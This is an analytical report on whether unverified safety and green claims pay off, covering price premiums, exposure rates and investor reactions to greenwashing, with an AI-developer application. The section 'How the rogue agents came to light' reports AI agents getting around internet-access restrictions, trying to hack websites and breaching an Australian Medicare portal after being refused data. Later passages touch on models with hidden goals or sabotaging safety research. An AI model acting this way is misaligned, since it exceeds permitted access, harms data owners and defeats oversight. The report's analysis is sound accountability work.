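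The study cannot show what the unsupported claims earned, because no group saw a product without a green claim. The managers also chose from a scale of 0% to 40%, which may have made 15% seem like a normal answer. But the study does make the comparison that matters for a missing audit, using professional buyers, and finds no discount. In the invented example of the AI developer, wary customers reduced the claim's gain from $25 million to $15 million, but these managers' answers don't support a discount of that size.

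A company about to spend $5 million a year on an AI model can afford to have its lawyers and security staff ask for evidence, which few companies would do when buying copy paper. They may still not ask about the right things. A bank's security staff, for example, will want to know where its customers' data goes but may have no reason to ask who tested whether the model would help someone build weapons.

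### What people say and what they buy

Survey respondents don't have to spend any money, and they tend to exaggerate what they would pay. Khan and Hinterhuber cite a meta-analysis that puts the exaggeration at about 20%, which would bring the tea drinkers' 55p down to about 46p. People in both surveys were reminded to answer as if they were spending real money, and Ozdemir-Oluk also asked respondents to promise to be honest, so some of the exaggeration may already be gone.

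Differences between groups are more reliable than the premiums themselves, because the comparison between certified and uncertified paper is still fair if people exaggerate equally for both. Attention is a harder problem. A survey puts the label in front of people and gives them little else to think about, while a shopper with a full basket may never see it. Surveys can therefore measure how people value a label once they have noticed it, but not how many would notice.

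Amazon's Climate Pledge Friendly programme puts a green-leaf badge on products that hold at least one of several dozen sustainability certificates. *The impact of sustainability programs on consumer purchase behavior* (Proserpio, Goli and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon's sales records for about 45,000 American products. It compared the change in a product's sales after it got the badge with the change over the same weeks for products that had not got one. In the first 12 weeks, the badge raised sales revenue by 12.5% and units sold by 4.4%.

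These figures allow for changes in price, promotions, reviews and advertising. Sellers often promote a product more heavily when it gets the badge, and ignoring that would have inflated the estimates by 19–27%. The researchers also compared the same product in a country where it had the badge and one where it did not, and again found that the badge helped. They all work for Amazon, which has an interest in the programme's success, but outsiders have reached similar results. Wang and He (2025), in *Research: Products Labeled as Sustainable Sell Better*, found that demand rose by 13–14% for eight weeks. They estimated this from sales rankings, which are a rougher measure than Amazon's own records.

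The badge can raise prices too. NYU Stern's *Green Badges, Big Wins* summarises a study of 6,606 products in which both demand and prices rose. But the effect varies by product type. *Driving Sustainable Online Retail* (2026), which covers 43,614 products in 21 categories, reports a significant boost in categories that shoppers associate with gentleness rather than strength, so baby shampoo would presumably gain more than drain cleaner. Some AI customers may think about safety in the same way, and worry that a model advertised as very safe will refuse too many of their requests. A safety claim could fail to attract these customers, or even put them off.

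Every Amazon badge is backed by a certificate, so none of these studies shows what the same badge would have earned without one. Wang and He found that shoppers rarely look into the certification behind a label, which suggests that an uncertified badge might have earned nearly as much. But shoppers may assume that Amazon has checked for them, in which case a seller's own badge would earn less.

The certificate can also cost more than it brings in. Chu, Long and Zhang worked out the costs and benefits of the badge for one large Amazon seller, an electronics company. According to Proserpio and colleagues, the extra sales did not cover what the company paid for certification. Such a company would do better to make the claim without a certificate, even if the claim were true, so a missing audit is weak evidence that a claim is false.

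### What investors pay for

Investors usually have more money at stake than shoppers and more documents to read. *Surfing the Green Wave* (Latino, 2023) examines what happened when 95 American companies adopted green-sounding names, using words such as "solar", "water" or "green". Latino read the companies' official filings from before and after the change and found that 31 already had a green business, 29 moved into one after changing their names, and 35 carried on as before. One of the 35 was American Lorain Corp, which became Planet Green Holdings in 2018.

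Latino then measured abnormal returns, the part of a share's return that general market movements do not explain. Over the three days around the announcement, companies that were already green had no significant abnormal return. Those that later entered a green business gained 22%, and those that changed only their name gained 18%. Investors evidently could not yet distinguish between these last two groups.

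Investors seem to have found out later. Over the following ten months, the companies that had changed only their names had returns about 10 percentage points a month below those of similar companies. At that rate, an 18% gain would be gone within two months. Part of this apparently heavy penalty may have another cause. Some of these companies may have meant to enter a green business but run out of money first. Their shares would then have fallen because the companies were failing, whatever investors thought about the name.

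The gains are probably far too large to apply to an AI developer. Many of these companies were tiny, with shares that seldom traded, and leaving out the most extreme cases cuts the average gain for companies without a green business from 20% to 12%. The later correction may not carry over either, because investors could see in Planet Green's next annual report that its business hadn't changed, whereas no annual report would show them that a model has a hidden goal.

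Fund managers can also earn money from a promise. Kim and Yoon studied American mutual funds whose managers had signed the United Nations' Principles for Responsible Investment, a pledge to take environmental, social and governance issues into account. The funds attracted a lot of new money after the managers signed, but their scores on those issues did not improve. A safety framework is a similar public promise, and publishing one might attract money to an AI developer.

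The best evidence that investors do reward an outside check comes from Flammer's 2021 study of corporate green bonds, which are loans that a company promises to spend on environmental projects. Share prices rose when companies announced green bonds, and rose more when an independent party had certified the bond. Some of the extra rise may be a reward for better projects, because companies choose whether to seek certification and those with the best projects may be the most likely to do so. Still, bond investors already rely on outside opinions, such as credit ratings, and large investors in AI developers could learn to expect them too.

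### Labels and trust cues on AI

Research on AI has mostly tested how ordinary users respond to labels and other signs of quality. None of the experiments below tests a claim about severe risks made by a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models), though some come closer than others.

The study least directly related to this question is Dorsch and Deroy (2024), *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*. Its 478 participants read expert guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then judged imaginary cases in which AI helped someone plan a route, park or steer. The wording made no difference to how much they blamed the AI or how confident they would feel using it. People who read about "trustworthy" AI rated the technology as easier to use and more benevolent, but these were the only differences in 13 comparisons,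 and chance alone would produce at least one about half the time. Both words are favourable and neither involves a check, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a safety claim earns. At most, it suggests that a developer gains little by choosing one favourable word over another.

References are a better parallel because they look like evidence. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans answers that Google's AI had written to questions on subjects such as vaccines and inflation. Adding links to sources made people trust the answers more. Broken or invented links raised trust just as much as real ones, even though people could click on the links.

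A system card also cites many tests and papers, and a reader who takes the citations as proof without opening them would be just as easy to reassure. The parallel is limited because the participants had little reason to care whether an answer about inflation was right. A customer's legal team would read a system card more carefully, and rival developers and journalists read them too.

In the same experiment, Li and Aral used colour in some answers to show which parts the AI was unsure of, and people trusted these answers less, even when other parts were marked as certain. An honest developer who writes that a model is safe "with some uncertainty" may therefore look worse than one who leaves the uncertainty out. If customers react as these participants did, they unintentionally reward overclaiming.

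Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to an outside check on an AI system in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*. They asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much of it to hand to an adviser. One group had a robo-adviser, a program that invests money for its clients, with no mention of any checks. A second group read that TÜV, a German body best known for inspecting cars, had certified the program. A third read that the program had passed formal verification, a mathematical proof that it will behave as specified for every possible input. The fourth group had a certified human adviser.

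On average, people gave the unchecked program €51,700, the certified one €54,500, the verified one €56,000 and the human adviser €59,700. The differences between the three programs were not statistically significant, but the amounts varied so widely that the experiment could have missed a real benefit of several thousand euros. Trust was, if anything, slightly lower with a check than without, though people felt they understood the verified program better. The experimenters had told people that certification did not guarantee that the program worked correctly, which was honest but may have weakened its effect.

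Results had a larger effect. Participants' trust changed substantially when they next learned that the adviser had either gained 10% a year for five years or lost 3% a year. Judging partly by results is sensible for an investment adviser but works badly for rare disasters. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe, nearly all its customers will see years of good results whether or not the developer's safety claims are true.

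The experiment's setting differs from that of a frontier developer's claim, since the participants were private savers risking their own imaginary inheritance. But it tested whether people value an outside check on AI, and found no clear sign that they do.

People seem much keener on a check when they know it works and they will bear the loss themselves. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), 610 participants played a shopping game with real payments. They could use an AI assistant that earned them more money but needed their personal data. In most versions, the data might leak to a seller's pricing program, which would use it to offer them a worse deal. Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%.

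Afterwards, they could bid for a label that would protect them from a leak in a second round. The bidding method made it costly to bid more than the label was worth to the bidder. Even so, people on average bid more than the label could save them in money. They may have disliked leaks for other reasons or misjudged the odds.

This is the strongest sign in the AI experiments that buyers will pay for verification, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The label was accurate by design, and there was no unchecked label to compete with it. Participants also knew roughly how likely a leak was and how much they would lose from one. A hospital that fears an AI model will leak its patients' records is in a fairly similar position, and might well pay extra for an audit of the developer's data security. It has much less reason to pay for an audit of whether the model would help a stranger make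 a biological weapon, because the hospital would bear only a tiny share of the harm.

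## Estimating the chance that a false claim is exposed

If buyers pay almost as much for an unchecked claim as for a certified one, companies have to be kept honest mainly by the fear of exposure. But *p*, the chance of exposure, is usually the weakest term in the test, and it is often small because exposure takes several steps. Someone with the right access has to check the claim, the check has to catch the problem, the checker has to make it public, and other people have to notice. If each step has a 50% chance of happening, the chance of all four is only about 6%.

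The chance of exposure, *p*, is also hard to measure. Researchers can count the false claims that newspapers have reported, but to estimate *p* they must divide that count by the number of all false claims, including those nobody reported. They can avoid this problem by choosing a set of claims first, finding out which ones failed, and then looking for news coverage of those failures. Corporate emissions targets suit this method well because they come with a number and a deadline.

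### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their emissions by 2020. The targets came from CDP, which collects climate data from companies. The study includes only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought.

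Of these companies, 633 (60.8%) met their targets and 88 (8.5%) missed them. The other 320 (30.7%) stopped reporting on the target without disclosing the outcome. Some of the 320 had switched to a more ambitious target with a later date, but others seem to have dropped theirs because they were likely to fail. Among those that had promised to cut their total emissions, 63% would have missed the target, judging by the emissions they disclosed.

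The media reported only three of the 88 failures and none of the cases where a company went silent. That puts the chance of exposure at 3.4%, although with so few cases the true figure could be from about 1% to 10%. If 63% of the silent companies also missed their targets, there were about 200 more failures, and the chance falls to about 1%. In the invented example of the AI developer, the false claim earned $25 million. To deter that claim, the loss would have to exceed about $730 million at a 3.4% chance of exposure, or $2.5 billion at 1%.

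The low figure is striking because the 88 companies had reported the missed targets to CDP themselves, so nobody needed to inspect a factory or test a product to find them. Journalists took little interest in the outcomes of targets, even when companies met them. They covered 48 of the 633 successes, and 12 of those companies had issued a press release.

Companies that missed their targets faced few visible consequences. Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction in share returns or trading volumes around the release of CDP's data, the companies' sustainability reports and the media coverage. Compared with companies that met their targets, those that failed had no significant drop in media sentiment or environmental ratings, and did not face more environmental proposals from shareholders. The one exception was that companies that missed unambitious targets got lower environmental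 scores from one of the two rating agencies. The researchers tested whether the pandemic, overambitious targets or earlier news of slow progress explained the lack of a reaction, and found that none of them did.

Media sentiment and environmental ratings improved when companies announced their targets, though share prices did not react significantly to the announcements either. The media covered 89 companies' announcements but only 51 companies' outcomes, so a company could get credit for announcing a target and expect almost nobody to notice if it missed the target. Companies that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records, and the researchers suggest that some of them had noticed that nobody was tracking the outcomes.

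Investors can't punish a failure they haven't heard of, so their lack of reaction is better evidence of a low chance of exposure (*p*) than of a small loss from exposure (*L*).

### FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the cost of candour

The three companies whose failures made the news were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear. FedEx had promised to cut its aircraft emissions by 30% from their 2005 level but managed 27%, according to the trade publication Supply Chain Dive. In its own report, FedEx blamed the pandemic and growth in online shopping, which had kept older aircraft in service. *FedEx details hits, miss on environmental, civic goals* (Risher, 2020) shows that the local press in Memphis, where FedEx is based, had already covered the problem, based on an earlier company report.

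Kraft Heinz did much worse. In 2017 it promised to cut emissions, energy, water and waste by 15% per ton of product by the end of 2020. By 2019 its emissions were 8% above their 2015 level. Querolo (2020) reported for Bloomberg that an executive expected the company to miss all four goals. The company announced new goals for 2025 in the same week.

Kraft Heinz had a cumulative abnormal return of −5.8% and FedEx −4.2% from the day before the news articles appeared to ten trading days after. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. These are only two cases, and a lot of other news can move a share price in twelve trading days. FedEx had almost reached its target but lost nearly as much as Kraft Heinz, which is a reason to doubt that the missed targets caused the whole fall.

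All three companies that made the news had admitted the failure in their sustainability reports. Only 26 of the 88 did so, and just 16 of those used plain words such as "failed" or "missed". Jiang and colleagues worry that the public may punish candid companies more than those that hide their failures. The news coverage supports this concern, because if journalists had picked three of the 88 companies at random, the chance that all three would be candid is about 2%. Size may be part of the explanation, because all three are large, and large companies may be both more newsworthy and more likely to publish a frank report.

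The 3.4% is not a direct estimate of the chance that a false statement is exposed, because a company that missed its target may have fully intended to meet it. Most false statements are harder to catch than missed targets, since they have no deadline and nobody reports the true figure to a database. However, a journalist who found a lie would be more likely to report it than a target missed by three percentage points, because a lie is a better story.

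### How many green claims lack support

The chance of exposure also depends on how many misleading claims watchdogs have to investigate. McGuinn, McNeill and colleagues (2020), in *Environmental claims in the EU*, estimated how common such claims are for the European Commission. They screened 1,305 products and services in online shops and 1,616 advertisements, picked at random across 15 countries. About 35% made an explicit environmental claim, in words or with a label, and 23% made at least one that looked misleading to the screeners.

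Legal experts then examined 150 claims in depth. They checked whether each claim was clear, whether it was accurate, and whether the company had backed it up on the packaging, on its website or when contacted. The 80 claims (53%) that failed at least one of these tests counted as potentially misleading. The experts judged 61 claims (41%) unsubstantiated, 54 unclear and 47 inaccurate, and many failed more than one test.

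The European Commission slightly overstates these results on its *Green claims* page, where it writes that "40% of claims have no supporting evidence". The experts judged only whether companies had provided enough information, and a company may have good evidence that it did not provide. The 47 inaccurate claims, just under a third of the sample, are a better guide to how many were false, though some were judged inaccurate because of vague wording such as "eco".

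People sometimes confuse this study with a separate check by consumer authorities. The European Commission's *Screening of websites for 'greenwashing'* (2021) covers 344 claims that the authorities had selected as "seemingly dubious". They had reason to believe that 42% of these were exaggerated, false or deceptive, and found no easily accessible evidence for 59%. Because the authorities chose suspicious claims, we can't use these figures to estimate how common bad claims are in general. The authorities planned to contact the companies and have the problems corrected where necessary, so many companies may have had to do little more than answer a letter and rewrite a web page.

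If about 40% of green claims lack support, watchdogs can investigate only a small share of the unsupported ones. Suppose a market has 1,000 green claims, of which 400 are unsupported, and a campaign group can investigate 20 a year. Even if every claim it investigates is unsupported, the group will expose only 5% of the unsupported claims a year.

### Scorecards for AI developers

There are far fewer frontier AI developers, so each gets much more attention. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies. Seven experts graded them on 37 indicators, using public documents and answers to a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

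The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. This is similar to the emissions targets that disappeared, but this time the media noticed, as in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Other researchers are looking for quieter changes to developers' safety frameworks (*Silent Revision*, 2026). A frontier developer that breaks or withdraws a public promise therefore probably faces a much higher chance of exposure than the 3.4% for emissions targets.

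Scorecards are much less useful for promises about what happens inside a company. In 2023, AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on how well their public disclosures show that they kept these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

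The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, so a company that protected its weights very well but published nothing would get a zero here. So would a company that broke its commitment and kept quiet about it. Similarly, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside assessments of whether developers follow their safety frameworks are still limited, partly because so little information is public.

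Even a good scorecard can miss recent events. The index's evidence cutoff was 3 June 2026. By then, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had already tried to hack public websites, but the graders could not have known about it.

### How the rogue agents came to light

Outside investigators found those attacks from traces the agents left on other people's systems. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) is a study of records from a public web security service. It reports that agents had been using the service to get around restrictions on their internet access since at least 6 March, two months before the earliest incident previously reported. The agents also tried to hack three public data providers, including an Australian government website. The researchers, some at the research group Transluce, linked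 at least some of the activity to OpenAI.

They published on 23 September, more than six months after the activity began. Nolan (2026) covered the findings for Fortune the next day in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) describes how the security company Asymmetric began its own investigation in response to such reports and within days had traced OpenAI's agents to 55 websites. Most of the data the agents took was public. A company that avoids exposure for the first few months may therefore still see *p* jump once someone finds a first case and others know where to look.

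The breach of an Australian Medicare portal came out differently. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to parliament. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. The agent then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

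OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, about four weeks later, when it emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email the next day. OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September, but the news did not reach the prime minister's office until nine days after the email. By 24 September, 97 days after it happened, the breach was public and the prime minister was criticising OpenAI's response (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

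The documents show no sign that the agency knew of the breach before OpenAI emailed it. If OpenAI had not searched its records, or had not reported what it found, the breach might have stayed hidden. Cable and colleagues might eventually have found it, since they discovered the attempts on the other Australian agency without OpenAI's help. But they relied on the agents having used a service with public records.

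An incident like this disproves a safety claim only if it contradicts something the developer had said, for example that its agents stay within the limits people set. But an outsider would need to hear about the incident before using it to disprove the claim, so how incidents come to light is a reasonable guide to the chance of exposure.

### What companies report about themselves

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that Anthropic searched its transcripts for unauthorised access only after OpenAI had disclosed such incidents. Without that disclosure, the four incidents Anthropic found might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

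Self-reporting of this kind is valuable, but it has the same weakness as the emissions reports. Companies that look for problems and publish them get more bad press than companies that never look. A developer that expects criticism for every incident it finds therefore has a reason to search less thoroughly.

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must also tell investors about important risks in their filings. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether these filings cover the harm that AI does. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and used AI models to sort both into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare a company's filings from before and after the event.

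In half of these cases, the company disclosed the type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

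The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in a filing fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But a filing counts as covering an incident even if it contains only a general warning that AI can make mistakes, which exposes nothing. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%). Some of the others were probably too small to matter to investors in a company the size of Alphabet, and the rules do not require companies to report those.

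We can't estimate *p* from this study, because every incident in it was already public, usually through the media. It shows only that investors will rarely learn of a specific failure from filings. The study also leaves out companies not registered with the SEC, including OpenAI, which had more incidents in the databases than any registered company except Alphabet.

### Claims with almost no route to exposure

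False claims about what happens inside a developer are often exposed only if staff talk, and the chance that someone does rises quickly with the number who know. If each person who knows a claim is false has an independent 2% chance per year of telling outsiders, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 10% when five people know and about 64% when 50 do.

These numbers are invented, and the real chance per person depends on how the company treats people who speak up. The Future of Life Institute rates Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable on paper, but reports that Meta undermines it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company. It also urges Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to adopt and publish whistleblowing policies.

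False claims about the security of model weights are probably the least likely to be exposed, since even a successful theft may go unnoticed. Good security also means telling few people about the weak points, which leaves few possible whistleblowers.

A false claim that a model has no hidden goals is hard to expose. Staff can't leak what they don't know, so exposure depends on the model doing something revealing where an outsider can see it. It is also hard to expose a false claim about a model's ability to help with weapons once its safeguards are removed, because a criminal who got useful help would not report it.

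A claim that the company follows its own safety framework is easier to expose, because dozens of employees may know whether it really paused a project. Without a leak, outsiders would have to rely on an invited reviewer such as METR to examine the records. They would have the same difficulty checking claims about models that developers use only internally. The Medicare agent left traces on a government server, but an agent that sabotaged its developer's own safety research might leave none outside the company.

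False claims are most likely to be exposed when outsiders can test them. If a developer overstates its model's accuracy or its resistance to jailbreaks, a university group can find out within weeks, and a competitor has a good reason to pay for the test. For such claims, *p* could easily be above a half.

The chance of exposure also depends on how long a product is sold, and developers often replace their AI models within months. A false claim with a 3% chance of exposure per year has about a 26% chance over ten years, which might concern an electricity supplier with a long-running green tariff. Over the six months that an AI model might be on sale, the chance is about 1.5%.

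## Measuring how investors react to exposure

A small chance of exposure could still deter false claims if the few companies that were caught lost enough. For a company with traded shares, the share price gives the quickest estimate of that loss. Investors who expect lost customers, fines or lawsuits will pay less for the shares before the damage reaches the accounts. But share prices move every day for many reasons, so a fall on the day of a scandal may have another cause.

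### How an event study works

Researchers deal with this problem by estimating how the share price would have moved without the news. Suppose a newspaper reports on a Tuesday that a detergent advertised as plant-based is made mostly from petroleum. Tuesday is the event date because it is the first day ordinary investors could react.

Next, we estimate the share's *normal return*, the price change we would expect given what the market did. The simplest method uses the share's own history. If it has usually moved by 1.2% when the market moved by 1%, it has a *beta* of 1.2. The market fell by 0.5% on Tuesday, so the normal return was 1.2 × −0.5%, or −0.6%. The share actually fell by 1.5%, which leaves an abnormal return of −0.9%. If the company was worth $20 billion on Monday evening, the news seems to have cost its shareholders $180 million.

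Some investors hear news early and others react late, so researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over several days. If the abnormal return was +0.1% on Monday and −0.2% on Wednesday, the cumulative abnormal return for the three days is −1.0%, or about $200 million.

The last step is to test whether chance could explain the result. Suppose this share's abnormal return typically varies by 1.5 percentage points a day without any news. Over three days, the typical variation is 1.5 × √3, or about 2.6 points, so a fall of 1.0% is not unusual. For a single company, only a fall of more than about 5% would stand out. Averaging over 100 unrelated events reduces the typical variation to 0.26 points, so an average abnormal return of −1.0% would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

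Most studies use a more elaborate normal return. *Restoring Trust in Sustainable Finance* (Schultz, Senn and van 't Klooster, 2024) estimates it from about three years of daily returns for each bank or asset manager studied. The estimate also accounts for the fact that shares in small companies tend to move together, as do shares in companies with a low price relative to their assets.

### What can go wrong

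Other news often arrives at the same time as a greenwashing allegation. ESMA found that shares rose by a statistically significant average of 0.73% in the three days around purely environmental allegations. The allegations themselves presumably did not cause the rise. A few oil and gas companies accounted for most of it, and ESMA suggests that campaigners had made some of the allegations in response to new oil and gas ventures, which investors liked. Researchers often drop events that coincide with company results or a takeover, but they can't find every overlap.

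News can also leak before publication. A journalist may ask a company for comment on Monday and publish on Thursday, and people who hear of the story in between may sell their shares, so many researchers start the window a day or more before publication. An earlier start like this would not have been enough for FedEx's missed emissions target, which the local press had already reported.

The choice of window can change whether a result is significant. In Schultz and colleagues' data, the average abnormal return around complaints to competition authorities was −0.96% over three days (not significant) and −6.07% over seven days (significant). The average seems to be based on only two complaints. A researcher who tries several windows and reports the most striking result will often find an effect where there is none.

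A few extreme cases can distort an average too. *Greenwashing and market value of firms* (Xu, Tse and colleagues) found an average seven-day loss of 1.38% after greenwashing news, but a median loss of only 0.28%. *What drives stock market reactions to greenwashing?* (Dorfleitner, Eckberg and colleagues, 2025) found an average gain of 0.7% over 11 trading days, but more than half of that gain came from a single share that rose by 123%.

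Finally, event studies can include only the cases that somebody noticed, and those mostly involve large, well-known companies.

### The average reaction

In Europe, investors have hardly reacted to greenwashing allegations. ESMA studied 542 controversies involving large European companies in 2020 and 2021, and found an average abnormal return of +0.13% over three days. It found no significant average effect in any window it tried, up to 90 days after the news. The three-day result makes an average loss of more than about 0.2% unlikely, but its precision is probably overstated because more than a quarter of the controversies involved the same five companies.

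Dorfleitner and colleagues selected cases more carefully. Assistants searched news sites, campaign groups' reports and social media for allegations against large European companies from 2018 to 2023. Four researchers rated the severity of each case, and the team kept only the worst case per company per year, which left 296 cases. The average abnormal return was again close to zero. As a check, the team assigned random dates to the same companies and found no pattern, so the method does not seem to produce reactions by itself.

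Studies that include other regions have mostly found losses. *Greenwashing* (Ongena, Akyildirim and colleagues, 2024) reports an average abnormal return of −0.63%. *The cost of greenwashing*, from the investment newsletter klementoninvesting, describes the study's sample as more than 5,000 incidents in 12 developed markets, over half of them involving American companies. A company's first incident cost it about 2.5% in the days after the report. The company recovered most of that within six months, and later incidents had a smaller effect.

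*The Value of NGO Activism* (Brendel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of accusations by campaigners. It covers 1,211 allegations of misleading environmental or social claims, made by 329 campaign groups such as Greenpeace against 286 listed companies. Shareholders lost an average of 0.34% over three days. The loss was 0.6 percentage points larger for environmental issues likely to affect a company's finances, such as emissions at an oil company. The researchers did not check whether the allegations were true, but they found only one company that had sued over an allegation, and a court dismissed most of the company's claims.

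| Study | Sample | Window | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESMA | 542 controversies at large European companies, 2020–21 | 3 days | +0.13%, not significant |
| Dorfleitner and colleagues | 296 allegations against large European companies, 2018–23 | 11 trading days | +0.7%, not significant |
| Xu and colleagues | 121 news stories in 19 stock markets, 2016–21 | 7 days | −1.38% |
| Ongena and colleagues | More than 5,000 incidents in 12 markets, 2007–22 | – | −0.63% |
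| Brendel and colleagues | 1,211 campaigners' allegations in 24 countries, 2011–22 | 3 days | −0.34% |
| Schultz and colleagues | 90 events at banks and asset managers, 2021–24 | 3 days | −0.90% |

Geography explains some of the disagreement. All three estimates for Europe are close to zero, including Xu and colleagues' average loss of 0.23%, which was not statistically significant. The pattern elsewhere is less clear. Xu and colleagues found the largest losses in Asia-Pacific markets, at 3.46%, but from only 31 cases. Ongena and colleagues found smaller losses in Japan and Australia than in the United States, Britain and Canada.

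A loss of 0.34% to 0.63% would cost a company worth $20 billion between $68 million and $126 million, but most shareholders would not notice it among ordinary daily price movements. It is also similar to what companies lose over actual environmental harm. In *Shareholders and the environment*, Capelle-Blancard, Desroziers and Scholtens (2021) reviewed more than 100 event studies of industrial accidents, lawsuits and other environmental news, and concluded that the stock market losses are far too small to discipline companies. The average loss after harmful events was about 2%, but the median was 0.6%, and the losses were often temporary.

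Some companies lose much more than the average. In Dorfleitner and colleagues' sample, companies with less than €5 billion in assets did about 5 to 6 percentage points worse than larger ones. Companies did nearly 3 points worse over 11 trading days when general news media, such as the BBC, first reported the allegations than when other sources did, though this difference soon faded.

It is unclear whether a good reputation protects a company. Dorfleitner and colleagues found that companies with high environmental and social ratings lost less in financially serious cases, but Xu and colleagues found that companies with better ratings lost more. Investors might therefore give a developer known for its attention to safety the benefit of the doubt, or they might be more disappointed in it than in a rival that never promised much.

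### The DWS case

The best-known greenwashing case in finance involves DWS, the asset manager majority-owned by Deutsche Bank. Schultz and colleagues tracked its share price through each stage of the case.

On Sunday 1 August 2021, the Wall Street Journal published allegations by DWS's former head of sustainability that the company had greatly exaggerated how much it considered environmental and social factors when investing. DWS denied wrongdoing. Investors could first react on Monday, and DWS's abnormal return over the three days around that date was +0.6%.

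On 25 August, news broke that the SEC and the German regulator BaFin were investigating DWS. Its abnormal return was −17.0% over five days, a loss of about $1.37 billion for a company worth about $8 billion. Analysts at Citigroup called the fall "excessive". They thought sustainability rules were too subjective for regulators to enforce, "even if there was wrongdoing".

On 31 May 2022, German officials raided DWS's offices. Its shares lost another 12.6% over five days, and the chief executive, Asoka Wöhrmann, resigned. By the end of June 2023, DWS had set aside €27 million for possible settlements. On 25 September 2023, the SEC fined it $25 million, of which $19 million was for greenwashing and the rest for failings in its anti-money-laundering controls. The abnormal return was −1.0%, which was not significant.

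The test detected a reaction from investors when officials stepped in but not when a well-informed insider made allegations, though investors may have reacted to those too. DWS's share price varied so much that the three-day estimate for the allegations has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, so they could have cost shareholders $400 million without the test detecting it.

The fall in August was about 72 times the eventual greenwashing fine, so fear of a fine of that size can't explain it. Investors may have expected a much larger fine, or expected clients to withdraw their money. If they had mainly feared a larger fine, the shares should have recovered as its likely size became clear. The shares didn't recover that way at the announcement, but some of the recovery could have come earlier, when DWS disclosed how much it had set aside.

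Part of the fall may also have reversed an earlier gain. If investors had been paying 5% more for DWS because they believed its claims about sustainable investing, the first 5 points of the fall only returned the price to what it would have been with honest claims. This matters when comparing *G* with *L*, because a company is not worse off than an honest one until it loses more than it gained from the lie.

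### Official action or dishonesty?

Schultz and colleagues argue from cases like this one that investors react to greenwashing only when they expect supervisors to act. Across their sample, official investigations by financial supervisors came with an average loss of 6.5% and raids with a loss of 5.3%, while newly reported incidents, activism, complaints and lawsuits had no significant effect.

These averages depend almost entirely on DWS. The 6.5% matches the average of just two investigations, in which DWS shares lost 13.3% over three days and Goldman Sachs shares gained 0.4%. The figure for raids matches the average of three events, all at DWS. When Canada's competition authority investigated the Royal Bank of Canada, the bank's shares lost 0.8%, which was not significant either. Investors reacted strongly to investigations of DWS but not noticeably to those of the other two companies.

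The 0.9% average for all 90 events has a similar weakness. On 4 March 2021, the SEC announced a task force on misconduct related to climate and sustainability. Schultz and colleagues counted this announcement as a separate event for each of 25 banks and asset managers, whose shares lost an average of 2.1%. But it was one piece of news on one day, and it exposed no particular company. Without these 25 events and the DWS investigation and raids, the average for the remaining 61 events is almost exactly zero.

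Dorfleitner and colleagues provide better support for the idea that investors care about official action. Companies accused of breaking legal or environmental standards had returns about 4 percentage points lower over 11 trading days than companies facing allegations about their operations, and about 6 points lower over 21 days. Only about 22 cases involved breaking such standards, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The researchers also rated severity, giving the highest score to companies that had engaged in deceptive practices, but the ratings had no significant relationship with returns. If investors mainly punished dishonesty, the more deceptive companies should have lost more.

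Schultz and colleagues also point to accounting fraud, where share prices fall as soon as an allegation appears. They think prices fall because investors know that supervisors usually follow up. However, a company that has invented its profits is worth less even if no supervisor ever investigates, because the profits don't exist. The comparison therefore shows only that investors react quickly to news about money.

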